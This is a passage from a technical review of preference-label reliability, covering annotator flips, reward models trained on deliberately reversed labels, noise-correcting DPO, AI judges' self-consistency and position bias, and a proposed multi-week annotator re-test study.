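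In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2013), Johansson, Hall and colleagues tested whether swaps affect later choices of faces. Wu cites that work as evidence that they do. Taya and colleagues point out that participants rated the faces right after each swap, always starting with the one they had supposedly chosen, and that this first rating could have influenced what they did later. Even if the effect is real, it shows that misleading people can change their preferences, not that people reverse them without being misled.

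A follow-up experiment could test the connection directly by measuring flips before any swap. Annotators would judge the same pairs in two sessions, two weeks apart, with the left and right positions varied and without explaining their choices. In a third session, they would judge the pairs again, and the experimenter would swap some of their choices. If people miss swaps because their preferences are weak, they should miss more of them on pairs where they flipped between the first two sessions. If the cause is memory, trust or politeness, they should miss swaps about equally often on both kinds of pair. After the last trial, annotators would see both responses and say which one they had picked, to distinguish people who forgot from people who kept quiet.

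A fourth session could show whether the swaps changed anyone's preferences, by comparing flips on swapped pairs with flips on pairs that annotators had explained without a swap. The experiment would need to be much larger than Wu's, in which participants noticed only 18 swaps. A flip rate measured on 18 pairs would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

### How random reversals shrink score gaps

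Researchers who train models often call a corrupted label a flip, even though no annotator has seen the pair twice. "Reversed label" is a clearer name. Suppose that a label favours response A with probability p, and that an error then reverses it with probability e, whatever the responses are. The final label favours A if the original did and survived, or if the original favoured B and the error reversed it:

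(1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

Subtracting one half from both sides of this equation shows what happens to the preference:

new probability − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

Reversing 10 percent of labels keeps 80 percent of the distance from an even split, and reversing 30 percent keeps 40 percent of it. As long as e is below one half, the better-liked response still wins more often than not, so a model with enough data will still learn which one it is. At one half the labels contain no information, and above that they point the wrong way. (A lapse rate of 2e has the same effect.)

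In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two scores is the logarithm of p / (1 − p). A model that learned the new probabilities exactly would have these gaps:

| Original score gap | 10% of labels reversed | 30% reversed | 50% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 0.76 | 0 |
| 6 | 2.18 | 0.84 | 0 |

Label errors shrink large gaps in log-odds the most. If errors reverse 10 percent of labels, a response can win at most 90 percent of them, so no gap can exceed 2.2.

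Smaller differences also take more data to detect. If a fraction e of labels is reversed, a model needs about 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many labels to learn the direction of preference equally well for close pairs. That is 1.6 times as many at 10 percent and 6.25 times as many at 30 percent. For these pairs, 160,000 labels with 30 percent reversed are about as informative as 26,000 clean ones.

### Reward models trained on reversed labels

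Wu trained reward models on the 160,800 training pairs in Anthropic's dataset after reversing between 0 and 50 percent of the labels at random. One was based on DeBERTa, a language model with 86 million parameters, and the other on Gemma, which has 2 billion. Wu tested the models on 8,552 other pairs with their original labels.

Reversing about 16 percent of labels for DeBERTa and 33 percent for Gemma halved the average score margin between the preferred and the rejected response. DeBERTa's accuracy, the share of test pairs on which it gave the preferred response the higher score, fell by only 0.9 points with 10 percent of labels reversed, 2.5 points with 20 percent and 4.5 points with 30 percent. It did not drop to chance, a loss of 17.4 points, until 50 percent were reversed.

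Accuracy changes little because it depends only on which response scores higher, and random reversals don't change that. Under the formula, a model that learned the corrupted probabilities exactly would have its average margin halved by the time 25 percent of labels were reversed, but Gemma's margin shrank more slowly. Models trained for one pass over a limited dataset don't learn these probabilities exactly.

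Wu warns that a company that monitors only accuracy would miss the damage. With 10 percent of labels reversed, DeBERTa's accuracy fell by less than a point, but it ranked 11 percent of test pairs in the opposite order from a model trained on the original labels. Some of these changes would probably have occurred without the reversed labels, because models trained on the same labels from different random starting points also rank some pairs differently. Smaller margins can also be harmless, since if every margin shrank by the same factor, multiplying the scores by a constant would restore them.

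Wu also used each DeBERTa or Gemma reward model to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, then scored the winners with the reward model trained on the original labels. The benefit over a random pick shrank as the share of reversed labels grew, and vanished at 50 percent. The winners' scores from the models trained on corrupted labels kept rising as the number of responses to choose from grew. Wu calls this an illusion of improvement, but a rise is expected even with random scores, because the highest of 64 is usually higher than the highest of 8.

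Earlier work also found that reward models tolerate a lot of random label reversal. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained models with between 350 million and 7 billion parameters on four preference datasets. With 30 percent of labels reversed, the models kept between 79 and 95 percent of their best accuracy. Their predicted probabilities moved towards one half, as the formula implies.

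Shen and colleagues conclude that performance is unaffected until 30 to 40 percent of labels are reversed, but this understates the damage. Guessing already gives 50 percent accuracy, so a model whose best accuracy is 70 percent would keep 71 percent of it even if it learned nothing. On Anthropic's dataset, a 7-billion-parameter model kept 79 percent of its best accuracy. If its best was 70 percent, it fell to about 55 percent and lost roughly three quarters of its advantage over guessing. The loss was much smaller on the UltraFeedback dataset, where models kept 93 to 95 percent.

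A reward model's accuracy also doesn't fully predict the quality of the language model trained with it. Xu, Ye and colleagues cite a study by Gao, Alon and Metzler in which a 10 percent increase in reversed labels could lower a language model's win rate by 30 percent.

If annotators have fixed preferences and flip only through random errors, even the 32 percent upper limit on flips from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* corresponds to 20 percent of labels being wrong, because 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Judging by these label-corruption experiments, a reward model could still learn most preferences from such labels. But Wu's percentages don't convert directly into flip rates, because Wu reversed labels that already reflected annotators' inconsistency.

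### Reversing the closest pairs

Reversals do more harm when they are concentrated on pairs with small score margins. Wu reversed either the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest margins or the 30 percent with the largest. Reversing the small-margin pairs almost destroyed what both models learned, while reversing the large-margin pairs left it largely intact. For DeBERTa, reversing the small-margin pairs changed 40 percent of the rankings on the test set, compared with 23 percent for the large-margin pairs and 20 percent for random ones.

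Wu's explanation is that reward models learn mostly from close calls. In Bradley-Terry training, each label changes the scores in proportion to 1 − P, where P is the probability the model already gives to the response labelled as better. This factor is 0.5 for a toss-up, but only 0.05 when the model already scores that response 3 points higher. Once a model knows the obvious differences, close pairs therefore change it most, and reversing all their labels teaches it the finer distinctions backwards.

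This can't be the whole explanation, because reversing the label on a clear pair changes the scores even more, by 0.95 on the same scale. On that basis, reversing the clearest pairs should have done more harm. The explanation may depend on what the margins measured, which Wu doesn't report. If they came from a reward model, a small margin could mean that the model's scores didn't reflect a difference annotators saw clearly. Zhang and colleagues found that small score gaps didn't help identify the pairs on which annotators disagreed. Some of Wu's closest pairs may therefore have had firm, informative labels, and reversing those would do a lot of damage.

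Wu's reversals would differ from natural flips even if people really were near-indifferent on these pairs, because reversing every label in a group is a systematic error. In the formula, e = 1, so p becomes 1 − p. If people choose A over B 55 percent of the time, the correct score gap is 0.2 in favour of A, but after the reversal the model learns the same gap in favour of B.

Natural flips on the same pair would preserve the correct gap. An annotator with a 55 percent probability of choosing A produces about 55 labels for A and 45 for B in 100 showings, which corresponds to a gap of 0.2. If the annotator chose A every time instead, the model would learn that A was far better. Flips on near-indifferent pairs are useful because they show that the responses are close. Most datasets have only one label per pair, but a model can learn the same thing from many similar pairs.

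A habit shared by annotators would be a more realistic version of Wu's systematic error. If annotators always picked the longer response when unsure, their labels on close pairs would be very consistent, and a reward model would learn to prefer longer responses.

### Correcting for reversals during training

If reversals depend on the responses, a training method could try to estimate which labels are likely to be wrong. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) does this with a version of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. In DPO, a response's score depends on how much more likely the model is to write it than it was before training. The Bradley-Terry formula then turns the scores of two responses into the probability p that the labelled winner is better.

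Xu and colleagues assume that each label arises in two steps. The annotator first chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model, and something external, such as a distraction or deliberate tampering, may then reverse the choice. The chance of a reversal, e, varies from pair to pair. They estimate it from the lengths of the responses, how predictable the model finds the text, and the scores. Training then minimises

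loss = −log((1 − e)p + e(1 − p))

This is the formula for random reversals, with a separate e for each pair. In ordinary DPO, a label affects the model in proportion to 1 − p. The correction multiplies this by

(1 − 2e)p / ((1 − 2e)p + e)

Suppose the model gives the labelled winner only a 10 percent chance of being better. Ordinary DPO gives the label a weight of 0.9, while the corrected method with e = 0.2 gives it a weight of about 0.21. The corrected method therefore gives little weight to a label that contradicts a confident model if the label may well be wrong. At e = 0.5 the weight is zero, and above that the method trains the model towards the opposite choice.

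The labels alone can't show how much of the uncertainty comes from each step. If a response wins 60 percent of the time, annotators may be nearly indifferent and never make errors, or they may prefer it 90 percent of the time and have a 37.5 percent chance of reversing each label. The method has to use lengths and the other features to distinguish these cases. Xu and colleagues prove that it recovers the right preferences given correct reversal probabilities, and the right reversal probabilities given correct preferences, but in practice training starts without either.

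They also treat a reversal probability of one half as a sign that the pair is ambiguous, and count ignoring such pairs as an advantage of the method. But under their own assumptions, ambiguity appears in the first step, as a value of p close to one half. Ignoring these labels discards the evidence that the two responses are about equally good.

In the main tests, the researchers deliberately reversed preference labels and compared their method with DPO and four alternatives. The table shows accuracy on unaltered test labels for a Pythia language model with 1 billion parameters.

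| Dataset | Labels reversed | DPO | Best alternative | Xu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 0% | 68.2% | 70.8% | 73.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 20% | 58.6% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 40% | 51.9% | 54.1% | 70.8% |
| HH Golden | 0% | 98.9% | 99.2% | 99.6% |
| HH Golden | 20% | 83.5% | 87.8% | 98.1% |
| HH Golden | 40% | 58.6% | 62.0% | 98.8% |

The gains are very large when many labels are reversed, and two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters also gained 12 to 14 points with 40 percent of labels reversed. But these reversals followed a rule. Xu and colleagues calculated a reversal probability from features of each pair and reversed every label for which it exceeded 0.8. In these tests, their method estimated reversals from response lengths alone. In the example they plot, its estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with the actual reversal probabilities, so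 it could learn and undo a rule that random reversals would not have.

The improvement in the models' generated text was less consistent. Other language models compared this text with text from the model before preference training. With reversed labels, Xu and colleagues' method beat the best alternative by 6 to 30 percentage points on HH Golden but by only 1 to 3 points on UltraFeedback.

The results without added reversals are more relevant to real annotation errors. In those, the method was more accurate than the best alternative by 2.3 points on UltraFeedback and 0.4 points on HH Golden. But UltraFeedback's labels come from AI ratings, so its larger gain can't be due to correcting people's mistakes. Xu and colleagues also removed pairs with similar ratings from the UltraFeedback test set, which excludes many close calls. They had no repeated labels from the same annotators, so they couldn't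 check whether the pairs with high estimated reversal probabilities were the ones on which people reverse their own labels.

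## AI judges asked the same question again

Language models now supply many preference labels. An AI judge is a language model that receives a prompt, two responses and instructions, and writes which response is better. It has no record of its earlier answer unless someone puts one in the prompt, so researchers can show it the same pair 50 times without memory affecting the result, which is the main problem with re-testing humans. The surrounding software can still store an answer and return it for an identical request, which would look like memory. Norman, Rivera and Hughes switched off this storage for the repeated tests in *Reliability without Validity* (2026).

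An AI judge's label can flip because the model samples its output at random, because the two responses swap positions, or because someone rewords the instructions. Human re-tests rarely separate these causes, but researchers can vary each one separately when testing a model.

### Random sampling

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word and then picks one. A setting called temperature controls the pick. At temperature 1 the model draws words at their calculated probabilities, and as the temperature falls towards 0 it almost always takes the most probable word. For a judge that answers with a single letter,

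P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

where T is the temperature and g is the logarithm of the odds of A over B at temperature 1. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with g as the score gap. At g = 1, the judge flips on 39 percent of repeats at temperature 1 and on 21 percent at temperature 0.5. Near 0 it almost never flips, although its calculated probabilities have not changed. Near-perfect self-agreement at temperature 0 is therefore no evidence of a strong preference. A judge that gives A a 51 percent chance looks as firm as one that gives it 99 percent.

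In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models compare a pair of responses 50 times for each of 29 tasks, including writing, coding, maths and ethics. Both responses scored well when the judges rated them separately, averaging 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. The main test used temperature 1.

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mean share of trials against the most common verdict | 13.3% | 13.9% |
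| Median share | 4% | 6% |
| Highest share | 46% | 56% |
| Tasks with a share above 20% | 8 of 29 | 8 of 29 |
| Tasks with the same verdict every time | 8 of 29 | 10 of 29 |
| Mean share at temperature 0 | 2.8% | 7.9% |

Yagubyan calls these shares flip rates, but they are 100 percent minus response stability. Converting them to the rate at which two showings disagree requires the spread between tasks, as it did for the kidney choices. The published confidence intervals imply a standard deviation of 16 to 17 points, which gives

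2 × (0.133 − 0.133² − 0.16²) ≈ 0.18

Either judge would therefore disagree with itself about 18 percent of the time when asked the same question twice, not the one time in seven that Yagubyan suggests. Some of these disagreements are moves to or from a tie. With only two possible answers, the less common one could not exceed half, so the 56 percent maximum would be impossible without ties. Self-agreement of about 82 percent is higher than the 68 percent for people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, but those people judged different pairs from the AI judges.

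A minority of tasks produced most of the flips, as the gap between mean and median shows. On a typical task, two or three of the 50 trials went against the majority. The 15 least stable tasks account for about 90 percent of all minority verdicts. If the judges had gone against the majority at the same 13.6 percent rate on every task, all 50 verdicts would match less than once in a thousand tasks, but they matched in 18 of the 58 combinations of judge and task.

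Near-indifference would produce this pattern. Yagubyan's comparison of "easy" and "hard" tasks can't confirm that explanation, because it sorted tasks by how often their verdicts changed. Verdicts tended to be less stable on coding, writing and reasoning tasks than on factual ones, but there were too few tasks of each kind to be sure. Neither judge could tire or change its preferences between trials, so when people's flips cluster on a few pairs, fatigue and preference change aren't needed to explain it.

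Taking a majority vote over repeated trials makes verdicts more stable. On average, 11 trials were enough to match the 50-trial majority 95 percent of the time, though even 50 were not enough for the least stable tasks. But voting discards the flips, from which a reward model could learn how close two responses are.

### Changing the order

AI judges often favour a response because of its position. Suppose a judge's log-odds of preferring response A to response B would be g without this bias, and that coming first adds b to a response's log-odds. At temperature 0, the judge picks A if g + b is positive when A comes first, and if g − b is positive when A comes second. Swapping the order therefore flips the label whenever g is smaller in size than b. Order flips should also be most common on close pairs, and their number depends on both how close the responses are and how strong the position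 bias is.

Yagubyan shuffled the order of the responses between trials, so the 18 percent combines sampling and order effects. Yagubyan attributes the flips that remained at temperature 0 to small irregularities in how the company's computers process requests, but order may also explain some of them. A judge that always picked the first response would split its votes about evenly under random ordering, and on one task the minority share reached 50 percent.

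Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, measured the effects of order and repetition separately. They wanted to use a person's choices to personalise language models, and they had AI judges play people with different tastes. One played a hospital ward doctor who wanted radiology summaries to omit nothing important, and another played an emergency doctor who wanted them short. The judge for summaries, Qwen3.5-27B, ran at temperature 0 and judged every pair in both orders.

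When the researchers repeated 451 summary pairs about thirteen hours later, the judge's verdicts hardly changed. Among pairs with a clear winner in both sessions, the winner was the same 99.6 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the persona. This figure excludes ties and pairs whose verdict depended on the order of the summaries, which are probably the closest pairs. When these were counted as separate outcomes, kappa was between 0.90 and 0.97, so at most about 8 percent of pairs changed outcome.

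A model with fixed parameters does not change in thirteen hours, as a person might, so the interval mainly tests whether the software behaves consistently. But Norman and colleagues warn that a company can update a model it runs on its own servers without telling users, and such an update is the closest an AI judge comes to a change in preference.

Swapping the order of the responses had a much larger effect than waiting. In one comparison between two models, the verdict depended on order for 14.4 to 28.8 percent of summary pairs and, with a second judge, for 17.0 to 30.0 percent of image caption pairs. These figures are upper limits on how often the winner flipped, because they include pairs where one order produced a winner and the other a tie. The researchers kept only pairs with the same winner in both orders as training feedback. Like the filtering of the NVIDIA datasets, this makes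 the remaining labels look more consistent than the judges were.

Both of Yagubyan's judges are small models, released in 2024 and 2025. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges from nine providers, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, all released in February or March 2026. They repeated each comparison three to five times at temperature 0 for 16 of the judges, and also swapped the order of the responses. The average test-retest score was 0.943 on MT-Bench, a set of pairs with human preference labels. They define the score as agreement but also write it as Krippendorff's alpha, so it corresponds to changed verdicts on roughly 3 to 6 percent of repeats.

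Order mattered more for these judges too. The median judge changed its verdict when the order of the responses changed on 9 percent of MT-Bench pairs and 17 percent of pairs from JudgeBench, a harder set in which one response is objectively correct. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 12.7 to 38.0 percent. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their verdicts about 40 percent less often on the harder set. Both picked the correct response about 96 percent of the time, so few of these pairs can have been close calls for them. How hard a pair is therefore depends on the judge as well as the responses.

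Norman and colleagues turned off the step-by-step reasoning that several of the newer models normally do before answering. With reasoning on, those models could be more or less consistent, because the reasoning itself might differ between runs.

### Rewording the instructions

Yagubyan tested the effect of wording by having two judges compare ten pairs under two sets of instructions that asked for the same thing, with 20 trials each. The majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and pair. Chance alone would produce about one change, since Yagubyan estimates that a 20-trial majority differs from the 50-trial majority about 3 percent of the time. Wording therefore probably had some effect, but with so few cases the true rate of change could be from about 11 to 47 percent. The second version also told the judge to work step by step, so the instructions differed in more than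 phrasing.

Shen, Wu and colleagues found one case in which rewording a persona's description changed the overall result. They had built one summarising model for the ward doctor and another for the emergency doctor, and each persona preferred its own model. After they paraphrased the ward doctor's description, the share of order-dependent verdicts in that comparison rose from 49.4 to 73.4 percent. The ward doctor's model won only 34.5 percent of the 119 pairs that still had a clear winner. Paraphrasing did not change the overall preferences in the other five comparisons of this kind.

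The same judge had repeated nearly all its clear verdicts after thirteen hours, but that high self-agreement applied only to the exact instructions it had received. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for a similar sensitivity to wording in people. With a model, if everything else stays fixed and the judge is otherwise repeatable, the wording must have caused the difference.

### Repeatable but wrong

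Self-agreement measures *reliability*, here meaning how repeatable a judge's answers are. *Validity* is whether the answers measure what they are supposed to. A valid preference label usually matches the preferences of the people the model is meant to serve.

Low reliability limits validity. A judge that agrees with itself on 68 percent of repeats can match a fixed set of correct answers at most 80 percent of the time. But high reliability doesn't ensure validity, because a judge that always agrees with itself could match every correct answer or none of them.

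*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) compared two small AI judges with nine human annotators. All of them scored 300 responses from 0 to 100, on subjects such as maths, factual knowledge and writing. Each judge scored every response three times. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3 percent of responses, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3 percent. But LLaMA-3-8B's scores had a correlation of only 0.275 with the average human score, and Qwen2.5-7B's only 0.340. LLaMA-3-8B was more consistent but less accurate, and it scored responses 23 points too high on average. Its maths scores had almost no relation to the human ones.

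Disagreement among the annotators can't explain this mismatch, because the average correlation between two of them was 0.967. People rarely agree so closely about open-ended text. These annotators may have done so because the responses came from a very small version of GPT-2, an early language model, and many were probably plainly bad. The test also used scores instead of choices between two responses, and the judges have only 7 and 8 billion parameters, so the size of the mismatch is weak evidence about larger judges. The test does show that a judge can repeat a wrong score almost perfectly.

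Norman and colleagues found a similar problem in choices between two responses. They measured position bias by how far the share of verdicts for the first response was from one half.

| Judge | Released | Test-retest score on MT-Bench | Position bias on MT-Bench | Correct on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | April 2025 | 0.992 | 0.192 | 64.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | 0.988 | 0.125 | 80.4% |
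| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 0.977 | 0.038 | 96.4% |

Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable of the 16 judges and the most biased by position of all 21. If ties are rare, its bias of 0.192 means it chose one position about 69 percent of the time. Every pair appeared in both orders, and a judge that picks the same response in both orders chooses each position once. At least 38 percent of its verdicts must therefore have changed with the order. This minimum is rough, because the same calculation doesn't always match the paper's figures. For Llama 3.3 70B, which had a bias of 0.057, it gives at least 11 percent, but the reported rate is 7.7 percent, perhaps because the two measures treat ties differently.

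Among newer judges, GPT-5.4 still had a position bias of 0.083, while Claude Opus 4.6's was 0.004. A judge with a bias near zero can still change its preference when the two responses are swapped, since it may favour the first response on some pairs and the second on others.

On MT-Bench pairs for which a human expert had picked a winner, the 21 judges agreed with the expert 79 to 85 percent of the time, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the difference to chance agreement, but at the one-third chance level they assume, 85 percent agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. Much of the difference probably comes from ties, which the percentages exclude and the kappas seem to include. The judges may therefore match people well when there is a clear preference, but much less well in deciding whether there is one.

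Agreement between AI judges doesn't prove validity either. Tiwari's two judges correlated more with each other (0.531) than either did with the human scores, so they shared some of their errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats accuracy, order flips and the correlation of errors between judges as separate measurements. A panel of judges with the same bias would produce stable, unanimous labels. Similarly, Ziegler and colleagues' labelers agreed with each other more than with the researchers on summaries.

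## How to tell carelessness, near-indifference and preference change apart

Unlike AI judges, people remember responses they have seen before, get tired and change their minds, so a re-test of human annotators needs comparisons that can separate carelessness, near-indifference and preference change. Each existing re-test included only some of these comparisons.

### A re-test over eight weeks

In the first session, each annotator would make 60 judgments, each comparing a pair of language model responses, which takes an hour at a minute per judgment. Fourteen pairs would appear twice: eight ordinary pairs, four obvious ones and two in which the responses are identical. The other 32 judgments would be on pairs that appear only once. Annotators would see the 14 repeated pairs again after three days, four weeks and eight weeks, each time among 16 new ones. The ordinary pairs should be drawn at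 random from a real dataset, including close calls, because filtering those out would make annotators look more consistent.

Flips within the first session measure random variation, and the later sessions show whether flips accumulate. Three of the sessions are spaced four weeks apart, so they also allow Heise's comparison of three showings.

Memory is the biggest threat to this design, because forgetting an earlier answer looks like a change of preference. The researchers could vary the number of other pairs between the two showings from about 10 to 40. If annotators flip more often as the gap widens, as Camerer's students did, they still remember some of their answers.

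The software would randomly choose which response goes on the left at each showing, to expose anyone who always picks the same side. The pairs of identical responses would measure weaker tendencies to favor one side. If annotators pick the left-hand copy 60 percent of the time, swapping the sides raises the flip rate for two responses they like equally only from 48 to 52 percent, and the researchers could ignore the difference.

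In two of the four obvious pairs, one response would answer the wrong question, which anyone can see at a glance. In the other two, one response would drift into an unrelated topic in its last paragraph. An annotator who labels the first two pairs correctly and the other two incorrectly is probably skimming, which the kidney studies could not rule out.

A random half of the annotators would be allowed to call a tie, and the rest would have to choose a response. Everyone would rate how strongly they prefer their choice, and the software would record how long each judgment took. A second annotator would judge every pair on the same schedule, so that self-agreement and between-annotator agreement are measured on the same pairs.

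### What each explanation predicts

| Measure | Carelessness | Near-indifference | Preference change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips within a session and weeks later | equally common | equally common | rare at first, then more common |
| Obvious pairs | some flips | almost no flips | almost no flips |
| Pairs with a strong first preference | flips as common as on other pairs | few flips | flips possible |
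| When ties are allowed | flips continue | many flips become ties | flips continue |
| Identical responses, ties allowed | sometimes picks a side | tie | tie |
| Time taken when flipping | short | long | no clear prediction |
| Flips from the longer response to the shorter, and the reverse | equally common | equally common | unequal if everyone shifts together |
| Disagreement between annotators | at least the flip rate | at least the flip rate | below the flip rate if everyone shifts together |
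| Next label after A, A, B | usually A | A or B | usually B |

Most rows separate one explanation from the other two, but only the last separates all three. Suppose an annotator picks A twice in the first session and B three days later. If they have a firm preference and give the wrong label 10 percent of the time, their next label will be A in 82 percent of such cases. If they are choosing at random, it will be A in 50 percent. If their preference has changed, and has a 10 percent chance of changing back before the next session, it will be A in only 10 percent. With fixed choice probabilities, this pattern or its mirror image (B, B, A) occurs half as often as flips do, so at a flip rate of 25 percent, one in eight repeated pairs would show it.

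Other causes can produce the same pattern as each of the three. Skimming looks like near-indifference on the easiest of the obvious pairs, but skimmers answer quickly and miss the stray paragraph. If ties are allowed, careless annotators may choose them to avoid deciding, which would show up as ties on obvious pairs. A passing mood looks like a lapse in attention because the annotator returns to the old answer in the next session. Showing each pair twice in the later sessions too would help separate the two, since a mood should affect both labels and a lapse only one, but it would make those sessions longer.

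Ghafouri and colleagues propose similar checks but link each to a single cause, such as non-attitudes or constructed preferences. A lapse of attention can also change someone's answer to a repeated or reworded item, so these checks can't identify the cause unless annotators also label pairs in which one response is obviously better.

They also point out that re-testing cannot show whether annotators understand the instructions differently. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each can repeat their own labels on every re-test, and researchers would then count their disagreement as a lasting difference in preference. To find out that the annotators were answering different questions, researchers would have to interview them about how they understood the instructions.

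In an invented example, annotators flip on 5 percent of obvious pairs, on 20 percent of ordinary pairs within a session and on 26 percent of ordinary pairs after eight weeks. If they are careless equally often on both kinds of pair, removing careless answers would lower the 20 percent to about 17, so near-indifference would account for most flips within a session. The 6-point rise over eight weeks would mean that preferences had changed on about 10 percent of pairs, or on fewer if annotators still remembered some of their answers when they repeated pairs in the first session.

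### How many annotators the study needs

To estimate a flip rate of 25 percent to within 3 points, with 95 percent confidence, the study needs 1.96² × 0.25 × 0.75 / 0.03², or about 800, independent repeats. Repeats from one person are not fully independent, because some people flip more than others. Survey statisticians correct for this with the Kish design effect:

independent repeats = total repeats / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

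Here m is the number of repeated pairs per annotator, and ρ is the correlation between one person's results on different pairs. Even a small correlation matters when m is large, as these figures for ρ = 0.05 show.

| Annotators | Repeated pairs each | Total repeats | Equivalent independent repeats | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 800 | about 160 | 6.7 points |
| 40 | 20 | 800 | about 410 | 4.2 points |
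| 100 | 8 | 800 | about 590 | 3.5 points |
| 135 | 8 | 1,080 | 800 | 3.0 points |

Ten annotators could not reach the target however many pairs they repeated, because their labels would be worth at most 10 / 0.05, or 200, independent repeats. But with only eight repeats per person, the study can describe the group, not identify which annotators are unreliable.

The true correlation might be well below 0.05. In the two-week re-test by Abercrombie and colleagues, self-agreement varied so little among the 16 annotators that the correlation comes to about 0.005. But all of them had perfect approval records, and a less carefully selected group would probably vary more. The safety raters whom Aroyo and colleagues re-tested differed widely in how often they contradicted themselves.

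Flips also cluster on close pairs, so two annotators who judge the same pair provide less information than two who judge different pairs. If the correlation between flips on the same pair were 0.2, the 1,080 repeats would provide as much information as about 700 independent ones, and the margin of error would widen to 3.2 points.

Detecting preference change takes about as many repeats. With 800 independent repeats, the study would have roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the flip rate from 20 percent within a session to 25 percent weeks later. The flip rate would rise that much if annotators changed their preferences on about 8 percent of pairs.

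The study needs 135 annotators in each half for a 3-point margin both with and without a tie option. Each annotator would make 150 judgments over the four sessions. At 50 cents a judgment, the total would be about $20,000. Many more people than this would have to start, since Keswani and colleagues could analyse data from fewer than a third of those they recruited. Those who drop out may be the less careful ones, which would make lapses look rarer than they are.

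### Checking for circular preferences

A cheaper check needs only one session and no repeated pairs. If an annotator prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the labels conflict. Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, proposes using the share of such cycles to measure an annotator's consistency. Amidei also cites a warning that re-tests can create some of the inconsistency they measure, because longer work makes people tired and careless. The eight-week study could check for this by comparing labels on obvious pairs early and late in a session.

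Checking for circular preferences (A over B, B over C, but C over A) is a weak test of carelessness when annotators must choose one of two responses. Three choices have eight possible combinations, and only two are circular, so someone who answers at random passes 75 percent of the time. Amidei therefore considers the method unsuitable for forced choices. Allowing ties lowers the chance of passing at random to 13 in 27, or 48 percent. However, an annotator may see no difference between A and B or between B and C, yet notice the larger difference between A and C, and these honest answers are counted as inconsistent. Someone who calls every pair a tie also passes every time.

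Counting circular triples also greatly underestimates how often annotators flip. If annotators have a fixed order of preference and are equally likely to mislabel each of the three pairs, the share of circular triples is exactly half the flip rate. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the share is even lower relative to the flip rate. With scores of 0, 1 and 2, for example, annotators would flip on 33 percent of the pairs but produce only 13 percent circular triples.

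The method works less well for broad criteria such as overall quality, as Amidei acknowledges. An annotator might prefer A to B because it is more accurate, B to C because it is clearer, and C to A because it is shorter. The criterion changes from pair to pair, so re-testing each pair might find no flips. Amidei reports no data, so that work doesn't show how closely circles and flips correspond in practice. The check could still be useful for existing datasets in which one person compared at least three responses to the same prompt in pairs, but not for rankings, because a ranking cannot contain a circle.

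### Asking annotators how sure they are

Researchers could also ask annotators to predict how many times out of ten they would choose the same response again. An answer of nine implies a flip rate of 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18 percent. If annotators who say nine actually flip on 30 percent of pairs, researchers could use that difference to correct the predictions in a much larger dataset where nobody judged a pair twice.

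The evidence for this shortcut is weak. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated their strong preferences more often than slight ones, but the difference could be due to chance. Annotators from different companies also seem to use strength ratings differently, so a correction based on one company's annotators may not work for another's.

Even if annotators judged their confidence well, their ratings would mainly capture near-indifference. Someone who misses an error in a response can feel certain about the wrong choice, and people can't easily foresee how their preferences will change. Asking for a prediction may also lead them to try to make later choices that match it. The study could avoid this by asking only at the last showing, then comparing the answers with the flips that had already occurred.

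### Paying annotators for consistency

Liu and colleagues want companies to use repeated pairs to monitor annotators and set their pay. The usual alternative is to have an expert label some of the same pairs, but on close pairs the expert's label gives little information about how careful the annotator was. If the annotator and the expert each have a 60 percent chance of choosing A, they agree 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for an annotator who tosses a coin. Liu and colleagues calculate that on three of four preference datasets, a company would have to inspect between 100 and 500 labels per annotator to tell careful work from careless work reasonably well, even with an ideal test.

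Repeats give more information per inspected label if careful annotators agree with themselves at least as often as with the expert. Liu and colleagues express this condition as 1 − δ ≥ c̄, where δ is the chance that a careful annotator guesses on the second showing and c̄ measures how strongly the annotator's and the expert's preferences align. The condition is easy to meet when annotators have settled but differing preferences, as most participants in the kidney studies did. But if the annotator in the 60 percent example is personally undecided, they also agree with themselves only 52 percent of the time, so repeats have no advantage.

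The test can be unfair even when the condition is met. Liu and colleagues usually set δ at 0.02, so a careful annotator agrees with themselves 99 percent of the time. They also try values up to 0.20, or 90 percent self-agreement. They assumed these values and simulated the annotators' answers. The 80 percent self-agreement on the evenly divided kidney pair implies a δ of 0.40 if participants were careful throughout, and the 74 percent in the re-test by Abercrombie and colleagues implies about 0.5.

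Suppose a company believes that δ is 0.02 and wants to reward annotators who take care on 95 percent of pairs, but not those who take care on only 80 percent. It would expect self-agreement of about 97 percent from the first group and 89 percent from the second, so it might pay a bonus to annotators who repeat their original label on at least 93 of 100 repeated pairs. An annotator who reads every pair carefully, but whose self-agreement is 80 percent because many of the pairs are close, would earn that bonus less than once in a thousand attempts. The company would conclude that this annotator had been careless on about 39 percent of pairs.

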